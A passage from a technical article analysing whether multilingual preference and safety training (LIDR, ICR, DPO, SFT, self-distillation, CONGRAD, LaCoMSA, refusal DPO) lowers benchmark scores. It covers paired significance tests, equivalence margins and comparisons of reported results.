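| 1% | 0.09 | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| 2% | 0.12 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 0.28 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 49% (unrelated answers) | 0.61 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The calculation with separate tests assumes that the two models' answers are unconnected, as in the bottom row. If each model answered about 57% of the questions correctly, one would then be right and the other wrong on 49% of them. LIDR is very unlikely to have changed the results on nearly that many questions.

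A paired comparison makes losses as well as gains easier to detect. If only 2% of the Russian answers changed during ICR, the fall of 0.40 points would be more than three standard errors and very probably a real, though small, loss. If 10% changed, the fall could easily be due to chance. Whether the decline in Russian was just noise therefore depends on the share of answers that changed, which Yang and colleagues did not publish.

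### Is 2% a reasonable guess?

Some answers change even when the model stays the same. Kübler and colleagues ran the same test on the same model twice, and 1.3% of the answers changed between right and wrong because of tiny rounding differences. With different software or hardware, 2.4% to 2.8% changed. But in some of their tests the model had to write its answers, and one different token can change the rest of a written answer. Log-likelihood scoring doesn't have this problem, so it probably produces fewer changes.

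Heavier training can change far more answers. *Synthesis by Design* (2025) fine-tuned a Qwen model on mathematics data, and 9.1% of the model's answers on the MATH test went from right to wrong. The score fell by only 6.5 points, so about 2.6% must have gone from wrong to right, and almost 12% changed in total. LIDR used few updates and a low learning rate, so it should have changed fewer.

LIDR's MMLU results give indirect evidence of how many answers changed. Scores in the six languages rose by between 0.07 and 0.33 points, and the standard deviation of these rises was only 0.09. If many answers had changed at random in each language, some languages should have gained a point and others lost one. We would expect a spread of about 0.09 points if 1% of the answers changed independently in each language, or 2% if the changes had a correlation of 0.5 between languages. This makes 2% plausible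 for LIDR, but six numbers are too few to be sure, and the spread would not reveal changes that were nearly identical in every language.

The changes on MMLU varied more with ICR, ranging from −0.40 to +0.68 points with a standard deviation of 0.48. Either ICR changed many more answers, or it really helped some languages and hurt others. We would need the answers to individual questions to tell which.

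Those answers would also show how much more precise an average over languages is than a single test. With 2% of answers changing, the standard error of LIDR's average is 0.12 points if the same questions changed in every language, but 0.05 if the changes in different languages were unrelated. In the second case, the 0.21-point rise would be about four standard errors, so it would be a real improvement on the test, whatever its cause.

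*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares many pairs of models on many tests and finds that the paired error of a difference is usually close to the error of a single score. Readers who have only the totals can therefore fall back on the single-score error, which is 0.43 points for LIDR's MMLU average. This is probably still too high, because most of Wang's pairs were different models, and two versions of the same model should agree more often.

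### Losses that cancel out

The paired counts show how many answers became right and how many became wrong, which even a precise measurement of the change in score does not. If 2% of 13,000 answers switched between right and wrong and the score rose by 0.21 points, then about 144 answers went from wrong to right and about 116 went from right to wrong.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that researchers should report these two numbers separately, since remembering one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. This is a stricter standard than the alignment tax, which is by definition a net loss. A lost answer would matter to a user who relied on it, but we can't tell from the benchmark whether the model forgot a fact or merely stopped guessing correctly.

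Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of lucky guesses and subtract it. Their formula assumes that a model that can't work out an answer makes a new random guess each time it is tested. For a four-option test with scores like LIDR's on MMLU, it predicts that about 6% of answers would go from right to wrong through guessing alone. If only 2% of answers changed between right and wrong, counting both directions, the correction would remove all the apparent forgetting. But log-likelihood scoring involves no random guess, and a slightly adjusted model will tend to favor the same wrong option as before, so the correction would subtract too much here.

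### Why "not significant" does not mean "no loss"

A significance test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that nothing changed, and a weak test can easily miss a real loss. If LIDR had lowered the model's true ARC score by one point, researchers using the errors for separate tests would have found a significant loss only about 7% of the time. About 31% of the time, they would have measured a rise. On MMLU, they would have detected a one-point loss 38% of the time. Researchers running an experiment like this would usually report "no significant degradation" even if the model had lost a point.

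To support a claim that any loss is small, researchers have to turn the test around. They choose an equivalence margin in advance, start from the assumption that the loss is at least that large, and see whether the data contradict this. With a one-sided test at the 5% level, the loss is small enough if

$$\text{change}-1.645\times\mathrm{SE}_{\text{diff}}>-\text{margin}$$

For LIDR's Llama model on MMLU, the left side is 0.21 − 1.645 × 0.61, or about −0.79. The model passes with a margin of one point, because the data rule out a loss that large, though not a loss of half a point. The next table gives this lower bound for all three models, in percentage points, again treating the two scores as if they came from separate tests.

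| Lower bound on the true change | LIDR, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | LIDR, Qwen2-7B-Instruct | ICR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −0.79 | −0.79 | −0.85 |
| HellaSwag | −0.80 | −1.30 | −0.93 |
| ARC Challenge | −2.4 | −3.1 | −3.2 |
| TruthfulQA MC1 | −3.4 | −3.9 | −3.8 |

The published averages are good evidence that none of the three models lost a full point on MMLU and that two of them did not lose a point on HellaSwag. They do not rule out a loss of 2 or 3 points on ARC. TruthfulQA has the widest range, but it matters less here because it mainly tests honesty.

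The MMLU result was close. With an error of 0.61 points, a model can pass a one-point margin only if its measured score doesn't fall. If LIDR had truly changed nothing, the Llama model would still have had an even chance of failing. This is a reason to plan the size of a test before running it. Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed. In one example, detecting a 3-point difference between two models with 80% power takes about 970 questions. Under the same assumptions, detecting a one-point difference would take about 8,700.

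Nobody chose a margin of one point before these experiments, and how much loss is acceptable depends on how the model will be used. Losing one point on MMLU means about 140 fewer correct answers on the English test. A company might accept that in return for a model that answers Russian users in Russian. Developers who plan to repeat such training ten times would need a much smaller margin, because losses of 0.8 points each could add up to 8.

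The bounds in the table are for averages over languages, and bounds for a single language can be worse. For ICR in Russian, the lower bound on MMLU is about −1.4 points, so the data don't rule out a one-point loss in Russian, although they do rule out a loss that large in the average.

Paired results would probably have been precise enough to settle most of this. If 2% of answers changed, the lower bound for the Llama model on MMLU would be almost zero, and if 10% changed, it would be −0.25. On ARC, the bound would be about −0.6 instead of −2.4, even if 10% of answers changed. The experiment may therefore have contained good evidence against a one-point loss on ARC, but readers can't get it from the totals.

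A paired comparison uses only the answers that changed, so the warning by Bowyer and colleagues about small samples is relevant again. If 2% of the answers on TruthfulQA changed, only about 16 answers would count, far too few for a normal approximation. Kübler and colleagues recommend calculating the coin-toss probabilities exactly, which is easy to do.

### What the standard errors leave out

All the errors so far come from the choice of questions. Repeating LIDR from the beginning would produce different responses, a different training order and a slightly different final model. The LIDR and ICR tables have one result for each model and training round, so they don't show how large this variation is.

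The errors above are enough for a claim about the particular model that Yang and colleagues trained, but a claim about LIDR as a method must also account for variation between training runs. If, for illustration, the effect of LIDR on MMLU varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, combining this with a paired error of 0.12 points would give an error of 0.32 points for the effect of the method. The rise of 0.21 points would then be only 0.6 standard errors, down from 1.7. Averaging over several runs reduces the error from this variation, but adding questions to the test doesn't.

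Wang compared pairs of models whose training differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. On one test, differences between these models were significant more often than the choice of questions would explain, so the seed itself affected scores. On HellaSwag, they were significant less often than expected by chance. This suggests that variation between runs may be a minor problem for HellaSwag, but assuming the same for the other tests or for preference training would be risky.

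The standard error also doesn't account for small differences in how researchers run a test. Kübler and colleagues found that moving an unchanged model to different hardware raised its score on one benchmark by 0.53 points. This is more than the change on MMLU or HellaSwag in any of the three averages discussed here. Earlier comparisons showed that changing the prompt format can have a much larger effect.

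Another problem is the number of comparisons. The two papers report 85 changes between the starting model and the model after round two, counting each model, language and measure separately. If the training had no effect and every significance test worked as intended, about four of these changes would still be significant at the 5% level, and about two of those would be declines. It would therefore be misleading to pick out Russian MMLU and report a loss without allowing for the other results that could have been picked. Testing only the overall average would be just as misleading, since a loss in one language might not show up in it.

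Kübler and colleagues suggest tests for both situations. A pooled test adds up the changed answers from all benchmarks and is best at detecting a small loss across all of them. A maximum-drop test takes the benchmark with the largest drop and calculates how often chance would produce a drop that large on at least one benchmark. Their formulas assume that the benchmarks contain unrelated questions, so anyone applying them to six translations of MMLU would have to allow for the clusters.

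Finally, testing each score separately ignores patterns across scores. The scores of LIDR's Llama model on MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC rose in all six languages, but none of these 18 rises was significant when tested separately. If the 18 results were independent coin tosses, the chance of all 18 being rises would be about 1 in 260,000. If the six languages always moved together on each benchmark, there would be only three tosses, and the chance would be 1 in 8. The true chance is somewhere between these, so the pattern is some evidence that LIDR slightly raised this model's scores. The Qwen2 model, with nine rises and nine falls, shows no such pattern.

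The same reasoning applies to losses. If scores fall by a few tenths of a point in nearly every language, the pattern can be evidence of a real loss even when no single decline is significant. A later section describes a study of refusal training in which scores fell this way.

### What a paper should report

A paper that claims to have found no alignment tax could support the claim much better by publishing a few more numbers. The most useful are:

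- The number of questions in each language, and a statement of what the ± values mean.
- The number of answers that went from right to wrong and from wrong to right, for each benchmark and language.
- The change in score with its paired error and a 95% interval. Miller proposes a table of this kind, and recommends errors that allow for clusters when a test includes translations of the same questions.
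- The equivalence margin, with a reason for choosing it, and the lower bound on the change. Researchers should set the margin before they see the results, and should apply it to each language if they want to claim that no language lost anything.
- Results from several training runs, or at least a statement that there was only one.

For Spanish MMLU in LIDR, the result could look like this. The scores are real, but the numbers of changed answers are invented to match them.

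| Spanish MMLU, about 13,000 questions | Result |
|---|---|
| Score before and after | 57.71% and 57.78% |
| Right to wrong | 126 answers |
| Wrong to right | 135 answers |
| Change, with paired standard error | +0.07 (0.12) |
| 95% interval | −0.17 to +0.31 |
| Lower bound for a one-sided 5% test | −0.13 |

With these numbers, a reader could see that a loss of even a quarter of a point is unlikely in Spanish. The published scores and their ± values alone rule out only losses of about 0.9 points or more.

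Most of this would take very little extra work. The program that Yang and colleagues used, lm-evaluation-harness, can record the result for each question, and Kübler and colleagues have released a script that runs the paired tests on those records. Wang recommends publishing the question-level results, which would let other researchers apply a different margin or look for losses in a single subject. Extra training runs take more compute, but each round of LIDR had only about 310 updates, so a group that could run it once should be able to repeat it a few times.

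## Which training methods and data lower the scores

LIDR and ICR changed the benchmark averages so little that interpreting the results requires statistics. Other kinds of multilingual training have lowered scores by 5 points or more, and in one case by 30. These cases test the argument's fifth premise, that a result found with one method carries over to others. One of them used DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was also the starting model for LIDR's main experiment.

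### SFT and DPO on the same safety data

Language models often refuse a harmful request in English but comply with it in Swahili or Javanese. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to fix this. The researchers took prompts in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali from XSafety, a dataset of 2,800 safety-related questions. GPT-4o wrote two responses to each prompt in the prompt's language, a safe one that was usually a polite refusal and an unsafe one that did what the prompt asked. The researchers then used SFT to train models to reproduce the safe responses, and DPO to train them to prefer the safe responses to the unsafe ones.

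They then tested the models on MMMLU in 15 languages, with five solved examples in the prompt. To measure safety, they used MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages. The failure rate in the table is the share of responses that GPT-4o judged unsafe or meaningless, so lower is better.

| | MMMLU before | After SFT | After DPO | Failure rate before | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
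| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 58.26 | 50.55 | 58.04 | 20.26 | 15.59 | 14.13 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.65 | 59.22 | 65.15 | 21.68 | 17.08 | 19.53 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 32.05 | 24.00 | 31.86 | 22.03 | 26.03 | 18.70 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 48.17 | 17.65 | 41.53 | 21.21 | 8.48 | 8.44 |

SFT lowered every MMMLU average by more than 5 points, while DPO changed three of the four averages by half a point or less. The scores have no error bars, but MMMLU has about 14,000 questions per language, so the choice of questions can't explain losses as large as SFT's.

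The averages don't show how much the results differed between languages. After SFT, Qwen2.5 lost only about 2 points in English, from 73.71 to 71.60, so testing only in English would have missed most of the damage. Its Japanese score fell from 62.56 to 35.59, and its Arabic score fell from 52.65 to 36.80, even though Arabic was one of the training languages.

Multilingual DPO lowered Llama-3's average benchmark score by 6.64 points. The same model's MMLU score rose slightly in LIDR, so the choice of model isn't enough to predict the outcome.

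### How fair is the comparison?

The design is fair in most ways. SFT and DPO used the same prompts and safe responses, and both updated all of the model's parameters. Qin and colleagues also searched the same five learning rates for each method, from 5e-7 to 2e-5. But they don't report which rates they chose, and the highest is 40 times the lowest. If SFT used a high rate and DPO a low one, part of the difference between their scores in the table comes from the learning rates.

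How they chose the learning rates could also have affected the scores. In a separate experiment with a fixed training time, they kept the version of each model that was safest on held-out prompts. If they chose learning rates by the same standard, they could have picked a rate that improved safety but severely lowered MMMLU scores.

DPO might also have preserved the scores simply because it changed the models less. That is plausible for Qwen3, whose failure rate fell by 2 points with DPO and almost 5 with SFT. It doesn't explain the other three models. DPO made Qwen2.5 and Llama-2 safer than SFT did. On Llama-3, the two methods reached nearly the same failure rate, but SFT cost 30.5 points on MMMLU and DPO cost 6.6. (On a second set of harmful prompts, SFT left Llama-3 somewhat safer than DPO did, with failure rates of 5.24% and 8.62%.)

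A bigger limitation is that these models were trained only on safety prompts, with responses written by another model, while developers normally include many ordinary requests in SFT. The experiment shows that this kind of SFT can do severe damage, but it is much weaker evidence about SFT on a broad mixture of instructions.

The SFT comparison in the LIDR paper is closer to ordinary practice because it used general instructions and the model's own translated answers. SFT lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's English win rate by 3 points and Qwen2-7B-Instruct's from 24.39% to 20.79%, whereas both models improved in English with LIDR. But LIDR also trained on English preference pairs, while the SFT data seems to have contained only translations into other languages, so the lack of English examples could explain the falls. The paper gives no SFT scores on the four benchmarks.

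### Lost knowledge or missing answers?

After SFT, Llama-3 averaged 17.65%, with 5.00% in French and 2.94% in Yoruba. A lack of knowledge can't explain scores this far below the 25% expected from guessing. Log-likelihood scoring always selects one of the options, so a model would score 3% only if it ranked the right answer below another option almost every time. Qin and colleagues almost certainly had the models write their answers and marked responses without a clear choice as wrong.

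Results on MGSM, the multilingual mathematics test that requires written solutions, help to show what went wrong. The next table compares Llama-3-8B-Instruct's scores on the two tests. It includes rDPO, a variant of DPO meant to tolerate mislabeled pairs.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MMMLU, English | MMMLU, Swahili | MGSM, English | MGSM, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 62.46 | 36.43 | 78.8 | 30.4 |
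| After DPO | 61.56 | 17.38 | 79.6 | 34.8 |
| After rDPO | 57.41 | 3.20 | 79.2 | 30.4 |
| After SFT | 28.28 | 13.74 | 44.4 | 4.0 |

After rDPO, the model's MMMLU score in Swahili fell to 3.20%, but it solved the same number of Swahili mathematics problems as before. In Bengali, its MMMLU score fell from 38.54% to 10.34%, while its score on MGSM, the mathematics test, only slipped from 38.4% to 38.0%. The model had probably stopped answering multiple-choice questions in the expected form, since it could not have kept its mathematics scores if it had forgotten Swahili or Bengali. The same problem likely explains part of the loss after DPO, since the Swahili score of 17.38% is also below chance.

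SFT also lowered mathematics scores, with the Spanish MGSM score falling from 62.0 to 2.4. The model may have lost the ability to solve the problems, or it may have learned to refuse nearly everything, because its training data consisted largely of refusals. We would need to read its responses to know.

The DPO result on Llama-3 is a real loss for a user who asks a question in Swahili and gets no usable answer, but it may involve little forgetting. LIDR and ICR used log-likelihood scoring, which would have hidden most failures to give a usable answer. Their results might have been less reassuring if their models had been tested the way Llama-3 was here, and Llama-3's loss might have been much smaller under log-likelihood scoring.

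### Learning from the model's own English reasoning

Qin and colleagues also developed a method that makes models much safer without lowering MMMLU. They call it multilingual self-distillation. Distillation means training one model, the student, to match the probabilities of another, the teacher. In this case both are copies of the same model, but the teacher gets more information. For a harmful question in Bengali, training takes these steps:

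1. The student sees only the Bengali question and writes a response.
2. The teacher sees the Bengali question, its English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali.
3. At each token of the student's response, the training program compares the probabilities that the two copies give to possible next tokens.
4. It adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The teacher stays frozen.

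The loss for a response $y$ is

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} w_t\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_S(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,p_T(\cdot\mid x,x_{\mathrm{en}},c,y_{<t})\bigr)$$

Here $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities, $x$ is the question, $x_{\mathrm{en}}$ its English version, $c$ the instruction, and $y_{<t}$ the response up to token $t$. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The weight $w_t$ is large where the teacher is confident and the student disagrees, which often happens at words that determine whether the model refuses.

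This method changed the MMMLU averages by +0.54 points for Qwen2.5, +2.11 for Qwen3, −0.08 for Llama-2 and −0.01 for Llama-3. Their failure rates on MultiJail fell to 5.94%, 10.04%, 2.48% and 2.03% respectively, all lower than with SFT or DPO. A large improvement in multilingual safety therefore doesn't have to lower the scores.

### Why preference training may do less damage

One reason is in the DPO loss itself. Let $z$ be the expression inside $\sigma$, which grows as the model learns to separate the two responses. The gradient, which tells the training program how to change each parameter, is

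$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-z)\,\bigl[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\bigr]$$

The factor $\sigma(-z)$ is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.1 when $z$ reaches 2.2, and 0.01 when it reaches 4.6. Once the model clearly favors a refusal over a harmful answer, that pair has little further effect. SFT has no such factor, so it keeps changing the model until the model can reproduce GPT-4o's wording, including parts unrelated to safety. Common optimizers rescale the gradients, which weakens this difference but probably doesn't remove it.

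Researchers have several other explanations for the small losses in preference training, and the experiments above allow a rough check of each.

**A small learning rate.** Yang and colleagues used a learning rate of 5e-7 for LIDR, the lowest that Qin and colleagues tried. Smaller steps change the model less, and Chen and colleagues' experiments with native and translated instructions showed how much the learning rate can matter. But nobody has published SFT and DPO results at the same series of learning rates in this setting. Plotting MMMLU scores against the failure rate at each learning rate would show whether DPO still has an advantage when both methods make the model equally safe.

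Keeping the reference model fixed seems to help. In one test of self-distillation on Qwen3, Qin and colleagues moved the teacher toward the student after every update instead of freezing it. The MMMLU score after training was 66.76 with a frozen teacher, 65.59 when the teacher moved 1% of the way per update, and 58.46 when it moved 5%, which replaces half of the original teacher in about 14 updates. At 5%, the model also became less safe than it had been before training.

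In preference training, a reference model can limit drift, but it doesn't guarantee a small drop in scores. On Llama-3, ORPO and SimPO, which have no reference model, led to lower MMMLU scores (34.88 and 35.31) than DPO (41.53), which has one. But KTO and rDPO also use one, and their scores were lower still (33.79 and 22.86). LIDR replaced its reference model after the first round without any visible loss.

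The SFT term, a likelihood term added to the LIDR and ICR losses, may keep training stable, but it probably does not protect general abilities. ORPO has a similar term and lowered Llama-3's scores more than DPO did, though ORPO's lack of a reference model could be the cause. *CONGRAD* trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct without the term, and the model's scores still rose slightly. The term's effect probably depends on who wrote the response, because raising the probability of the model's own text requires little change to the model, while raising the probability of GPT-4o's text can require much more.

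There is stronger evidence that training on **responses the model wrote itself** lowers scores less. Qin and colleagues tested SDRRL, a method that trains a model to imitate translations of its own English answers. It lowered MMMLU on three of the four models, but in each case by less than SFT on GPT-4o's responses did. On Llama-3, the score was 34.28 after SDRRL and 17.65 after SFT. The two methods differed in their settings as well as their data, so the comparison isn't exact.

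Training a model on its own text doesn't always protect its scores. The effect also depends on what the model learns to do with that text, and on the model itself. In one variant of self-distillation, the student still generated every response, but the teacher was given a ready-made refusal instead of the English question and the instruction to reason. Llama-3's MMMLU score fell from 48.17 to 18.58, nearly as low as after SFT, while Qwen3 lost nothing with the same variant.

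These results fit the hypothesis that the drop in scores depends on how far training moves a model's probabilities from where they started. Training on text the model wrote itself, a low learning rate and a fixed reference all keep that distance small. Qin and colleagues did not report the distance for their SFT and DPO models, so this remains a hypothesis here.

### Remedies

The first remedies came from work in English. OpenAI mixed pretraining text into InstructGPT's RLHF training, and Lin and colleagues averaged a model's parameters from before and after RLHF. Both methods help preserve the model's earlier abilities, but with some risk of undoing the alignment.

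MPO, a 2025 method for multilingual safety, trains a model to prefer safe responses to unsafe ones as strongly in other languages as it does in English. Its loss also includes a term that discourages changes to the model's existing abilities. When Qin and colleagues ran MPO on the same GPT-4o pairs they used for DPO, the MMMLU averages of all four models stayed within 0.3 points of their starting scores. Llama-3 scored 47.87 after MPO and 41.53 after DPO.

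The pairs were the same, so the data can't explain this difference. Llama-3 failed more often on MultiJail after MPO than after DPO (11.84% against 8.44%), but less often on the second set of harmful prompts (4.38% against 8.62%). MPO therefore seems to have preserved the scores without simply aligning the model less.

### Conflicts between languages

If interference between languages lowers scores, removing the preference pairs that cause it should help. *CONGRAD* is an attempt to do this.

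Suppose a model had only two parameters. Training on the Spanish pairs would change the first parameter by 3 and the second by 1, written (3, 1), while training on the Korean pairs would change them by (−1, 1). To check for a conflict, we multiply the matching numbers and add the results, which gives 3 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −2. The result is negative, so a small step in the Spanish direction would increase the Korean loss.

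Li and colleagues remove the conflicting part of each language's direction with the formula

$$g\leftarrow g-\frac{g\cdot G'}{\lVert G'\rVert^2}\,G'\qquad\text{if } g\cdot G'<0$$

where $g$ is the direction for one language and $G'$ the direction for another. The Spanish direction becomes (2, 2), which to a first approximation neither helps nor harms Korean. In the same way, the Korean direction becomes (−0.4, 1.2). The sum, (1.6, 3.2), is the consensus direction. The method then ranks the preference pairs in each language by how closely their own gradients point in this direction, and keeps the top half.

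The discarded pairs include an English pun used as a slogan for an ice cream shop and a Chinese description of a family dinner with dumplings. The filter may therefore remove some of what makes preferences in a language distinctive.

To create the pairs, the model wrote four responses to each prompt and scored them itself. The highest-scoring response became the preferred one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. Each round used 100 prompts in each of ten languages, so it had at most 1,000 pairs. Li and colleagues ran five rounds and compared several rules for choosing half of the pairs. All versions shared an unfiltered first round.

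| Pairs kept, scores after round five | Gemma2-2B, Global MMLU | Gemma2-2B, ARC | Llama-3-8B, Global MMLU | Llama-3-8B, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 38.88 | 62.85 | 48.67 | 72.23 |
| All pairs | 40.48 | 64.03 | 49.47 | 72.57 |
| Random half | 39.73 | 63.12 | 49.23 | 72.42 |
| Smallest difference in length | 37.00 | 61.28 | 50.62 | 72.99 |
| Largest difference in length | 41.80 | 64.35 | 49.78 | 72.79 |
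| Smallest difference in reward | 36.40 | 61.99 | 49.40 | 72.66 |
| Largest difference in reward | 42.48 | 64.48 | 48.28 | 72.09 |
| Most conflict between languages | 38.81 | 62.81 | 49.11 | 72.41 |
| Least conflict (*CONGRAD*) | 39.18 | 63.38 | 48.90 | 72.28 |

Gemma lost 2.5 points on Global MMLU under one rule for choosing pairs and gained 3.6 under another. Llama's scores differed by only 2.3 points. The method, prompts and number of rounds were the same throughout, so a paper that tested only one rule could have reported either a loss or a gain for Gemma.

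The table has no error bars, but ARC and Global MMLU rank the selection rules in almost the same order, which would be unlikely if the differences came only from luck with the questions. The rules may still not be the cause. Each score seems to come from a single run, except those for the random halves, which are averages of three, and one bad run would lower both scores. Bad luck is less likely on Gemma, where the score with the smallest reward differences fell steadily from 40.03 after round one to 36.40 after round five.

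A reasonable explanation for that decline is that when a small model gives two responses nearly the same score, its choice between them is mostly noise, so training on many such pairs teaches it little that is useful. GPT-4o preferred the resulting Gemma model to the starting model only 40.9% of the time. The same rule did not lower Llama's scores, perhaps because Llama judges its own responses better.

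The best rule for selecting training pairs for one model lowered the other's scores, so a developer can't assume that a rule that works well on one model will protect another. Keeping the pairs with the largest reward differences gave Gemma its best scores but Llama its worst, below where it started. Keeping those with the smallest length differences gave Llama its best scores but lowered both of Gemma's. Some choices left both models above their starting scores on both tests, including using all pairs, a random half, the pairs with the largest length differences, and *CONGRAD*.

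The conflict filter mattered more for response quality than for benchmark scores. With *CONGRAD*, GPT-4o preferred Llama's responses to the starting model's 73.2% of the time, compared with 64.3% when training used the most conflicting pairs. On Llama, the most conflicting pairs led to slightly higher scores on both tests than *CONGRAD* did. On Gemma, a random half of the pairs led to a slightly higher Global MMLU score than *CONGRAD*. So conflicts between languages do not appear to explain the changes in multiple-choice scores in this experiment.

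Li and colleagues' March 2025 preprint compresses the gradients differently from the version published a year later, and it reports different win rates for *CONGRAD*. The final win rate for Llama, for example, is 72.58% in the preprint and 73.22% in the published version. However, the benchmark scores are identical in both versions to two decimal places. Newly trained models would be unlikely to repeat every score exactly, so the published benchmark scores for *CONGRAD* may belong to the earlier models.

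### Where small gains come from

Li and colleagues attribute their small gains to better use of the five solved examples, which is a more likely explanation than new knowledge. The models trained on responses they had written and scored themselves, so the data contained no outside source of facts. Gemma gained 1.15 points on Global MMLU in the first round, after at most 63 updates.

Qwen3's results in the safety experiment are an even clearer case. Before training, it solved 84.4% of the mathematics problems in Spanish but only 51.6% in English, even though it knows English better. After SFT on safe responses to safety prompts, it solved 92.8% in English. The training data can't have taught the model that much mathematics. More likely, the training changed how the model wrote its answers, so that the testing program could find them. English, Chinese and Japanese together account for about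 85% of the rise in Qwen3's average mathematics score, from 64.87 to 73.42. The same training lowered its MMMLU score by 5.4 points, so a researcher who used only the mathematics test would have reported a large gain.

A gain can also appear because researchers tested the two models differently. This may have happened in an experiment by Tran, O'Sullivan and Nguyen (2026), in *LaCoMSA*. They started from the same model as ICR, used the same 3,000 prompts and the same loss, and doubled the learning rate to 1e-6. Their method takes its reward from inside the model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which represents the text as a long list of numbers. In the middle layers, texts with the same meaning have similar representations even if they are in different languages. The reward for a response $y$ in Spanish, for instance, is

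$$R(y)=w(y)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\bigl(h(y),\,h(y_i^{\mathrm{en}})\bigr)$$

where $h$ is the representation in the middle layer, $y_i^{\mathrm{en}}$ is one of $N=10$ English answers to the same prompt, and the cosine measures how similar two representations are. The weight $w(y)$ is larger when the final layer's representation looks more like Spanish than English. Tran and colleagues also trained a version without this weight, called MSA.

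| Average over five languages | Before | LaCoMSA, round one | LaCoMSA, round two | MSA, round two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.49 | 55.28 | 55.11 | 55.24 |
| HellaSwag | 52.31 | 52.18 | 52.10 | 51.96 |
| ARC Challenge | 46.53 | 46.26 | 45.64 | 46.15 |
| TruthfulQA MC1 | 34.79 | 34.65 | 34.24 | 34.82 |
| TruthfulQA MC2 | 50.79 | 50.87 | 50.34 | 50.99 |

Tran and colleagues describe the losses as negligible. The largest, 0.89 points on ARC, is well within noise if we treat the scores as coming from separate tests, though a real loss could easily go undetected this way. By the same calculation, using the standard errors from the ICR paper, the 1.62-point rise on MMLU is about 2.7 standard errors. It would be the only statistically significant change among the averages for LIDR, ICR and LaCoMSA.

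But the MMLU scores are suspicious. All the trained models are within 0.2 points of each other, while the starting model is more than 1.6 points below them. All five of the starting model's scores also exactly match those in the ICR paper. If Tran and colleagues copied them from that paper and tested only the new models, a difference in software or prompt format could explain the entire gain. Two other teams' English MMLU scores for the starting model were 2 points apart, so such a difference would not be unusual. If Tran and colleagues did retest the starting model, the gain needs another explanation, since ICR used the same prompts and raised the average by only 0.15 points.

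A model's MMLU score can hold steady while its responses get much worse, as happened with MSA. Without the language weight, the reward favors English answers to prompts in other languages, because their representations are closest to those of the English examples. After two rounds, the model answered in the right language for only 0.6% of Spanish prompts and 0.1% of Russian ones, down from 75% and 71%. Its average length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 12.27% to 6.37%. Yet it scored 55.24% on MMLU, slightly higher than the LaCoMSA model, which answered in the right language 91% of the time.

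## Losses that multiple-choice scores do not show

In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) used ordinary DPO to train Llama 3.1 models to refuse harmful requests in European languages. The models' Global MMLU scores hardly moved, but the smaller model began to answer many prompts in the wrong language, similar to what happened with MSA. The paper concludes that multilingual training can make a model safer without degrading its general performance, as measured by Global MMLU.

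### Refusal training in 12 European languages

The researchers built a dataset, RefusEU, with 2,889 training pairs in each of 12 languages. The preferred response is always a refusal, and the rejected one is usually a harmful answer. They used DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ to train models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on these pairs. Both starting models were versions of Llama 3.1 that other developers had modified to remove refusals, which made the effect of the training easier to see.

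The table gives average Global MMLU scores over 11 languages, nine from the dataset plus Chinese and Korean. The last column is the share of harmful test prompts to which the 8B model gave a harmful answer.

| Model or training data | Pairs | Global MMLU, 8B | Global MMLU, 70B | Harmful answers, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's original Instruct model | – | 53.48 | 73.37 | 10.25 |
| Starting model, refusals removed | – | 52.35 | 72.97 | 59.38 |
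| English only | 2,889 | 52.36 | 72.88 | 2.52 |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 52.31 | 72.74 | 3.20 |
| All languages except English | 31,779 | 52.24 | 72.86 | 2.13 |
| All 12 languages (balanced) | 34,668 | 52.04 | 72.73 | 3.52 |

Balanced training lowered the 8B model's average score by 0.31 points. Scores fell in all 11 languages, by between 0.04 points in Chinese and 0.70 in Korean. None of these declines would be significant if we treated the scores as coming from separate tests, but a decline in every language is some evidence of a small real loss. The 70B model's average fell by 0.24 points, with declines in ten of the 11 languages.

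English-only training left the 8B model's average unchanged, with scores rising in six languages and falling in five. That run also used a twelfth of the data, so it can't show whether the loss comes from adding languages or adding data. Across the four 8B runs, the number of languages and the number of pairs increase together, and the loss grows with both. Researchers could separate the two effects by training one model on 34,668 English pairs and another on 2,889 pairs spread over all 12 languages. The 70B results fit neither explanation well, since training on six languages lowered that model's average more than training on 11 did.

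The loss looks larger when measured against Meta's original Instruct model. The balanced 8B model scores 1.44 points lower, but removing the refusals caused 1.13 points of that drop, and the DPO training caused only the remaining 0.31.

### Answers in the wrong language

Krasnodębska and colleagues also measured language consistency, the share of responses written in the language of the prompt. It was almost 100% for Meta's original 8B model. It averaged about 91% for the starting model and about 68% after either balanced or English-only training.

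| Llama 3.1 8B | Global MMLU, start | Balanced | English only | Consistency, start | Balanced | English only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 64.46 | 64.33 | 64.41 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| French | 55.52 | 55.36 | 55.65 | 97.9 | 22.3 | 95.1 |
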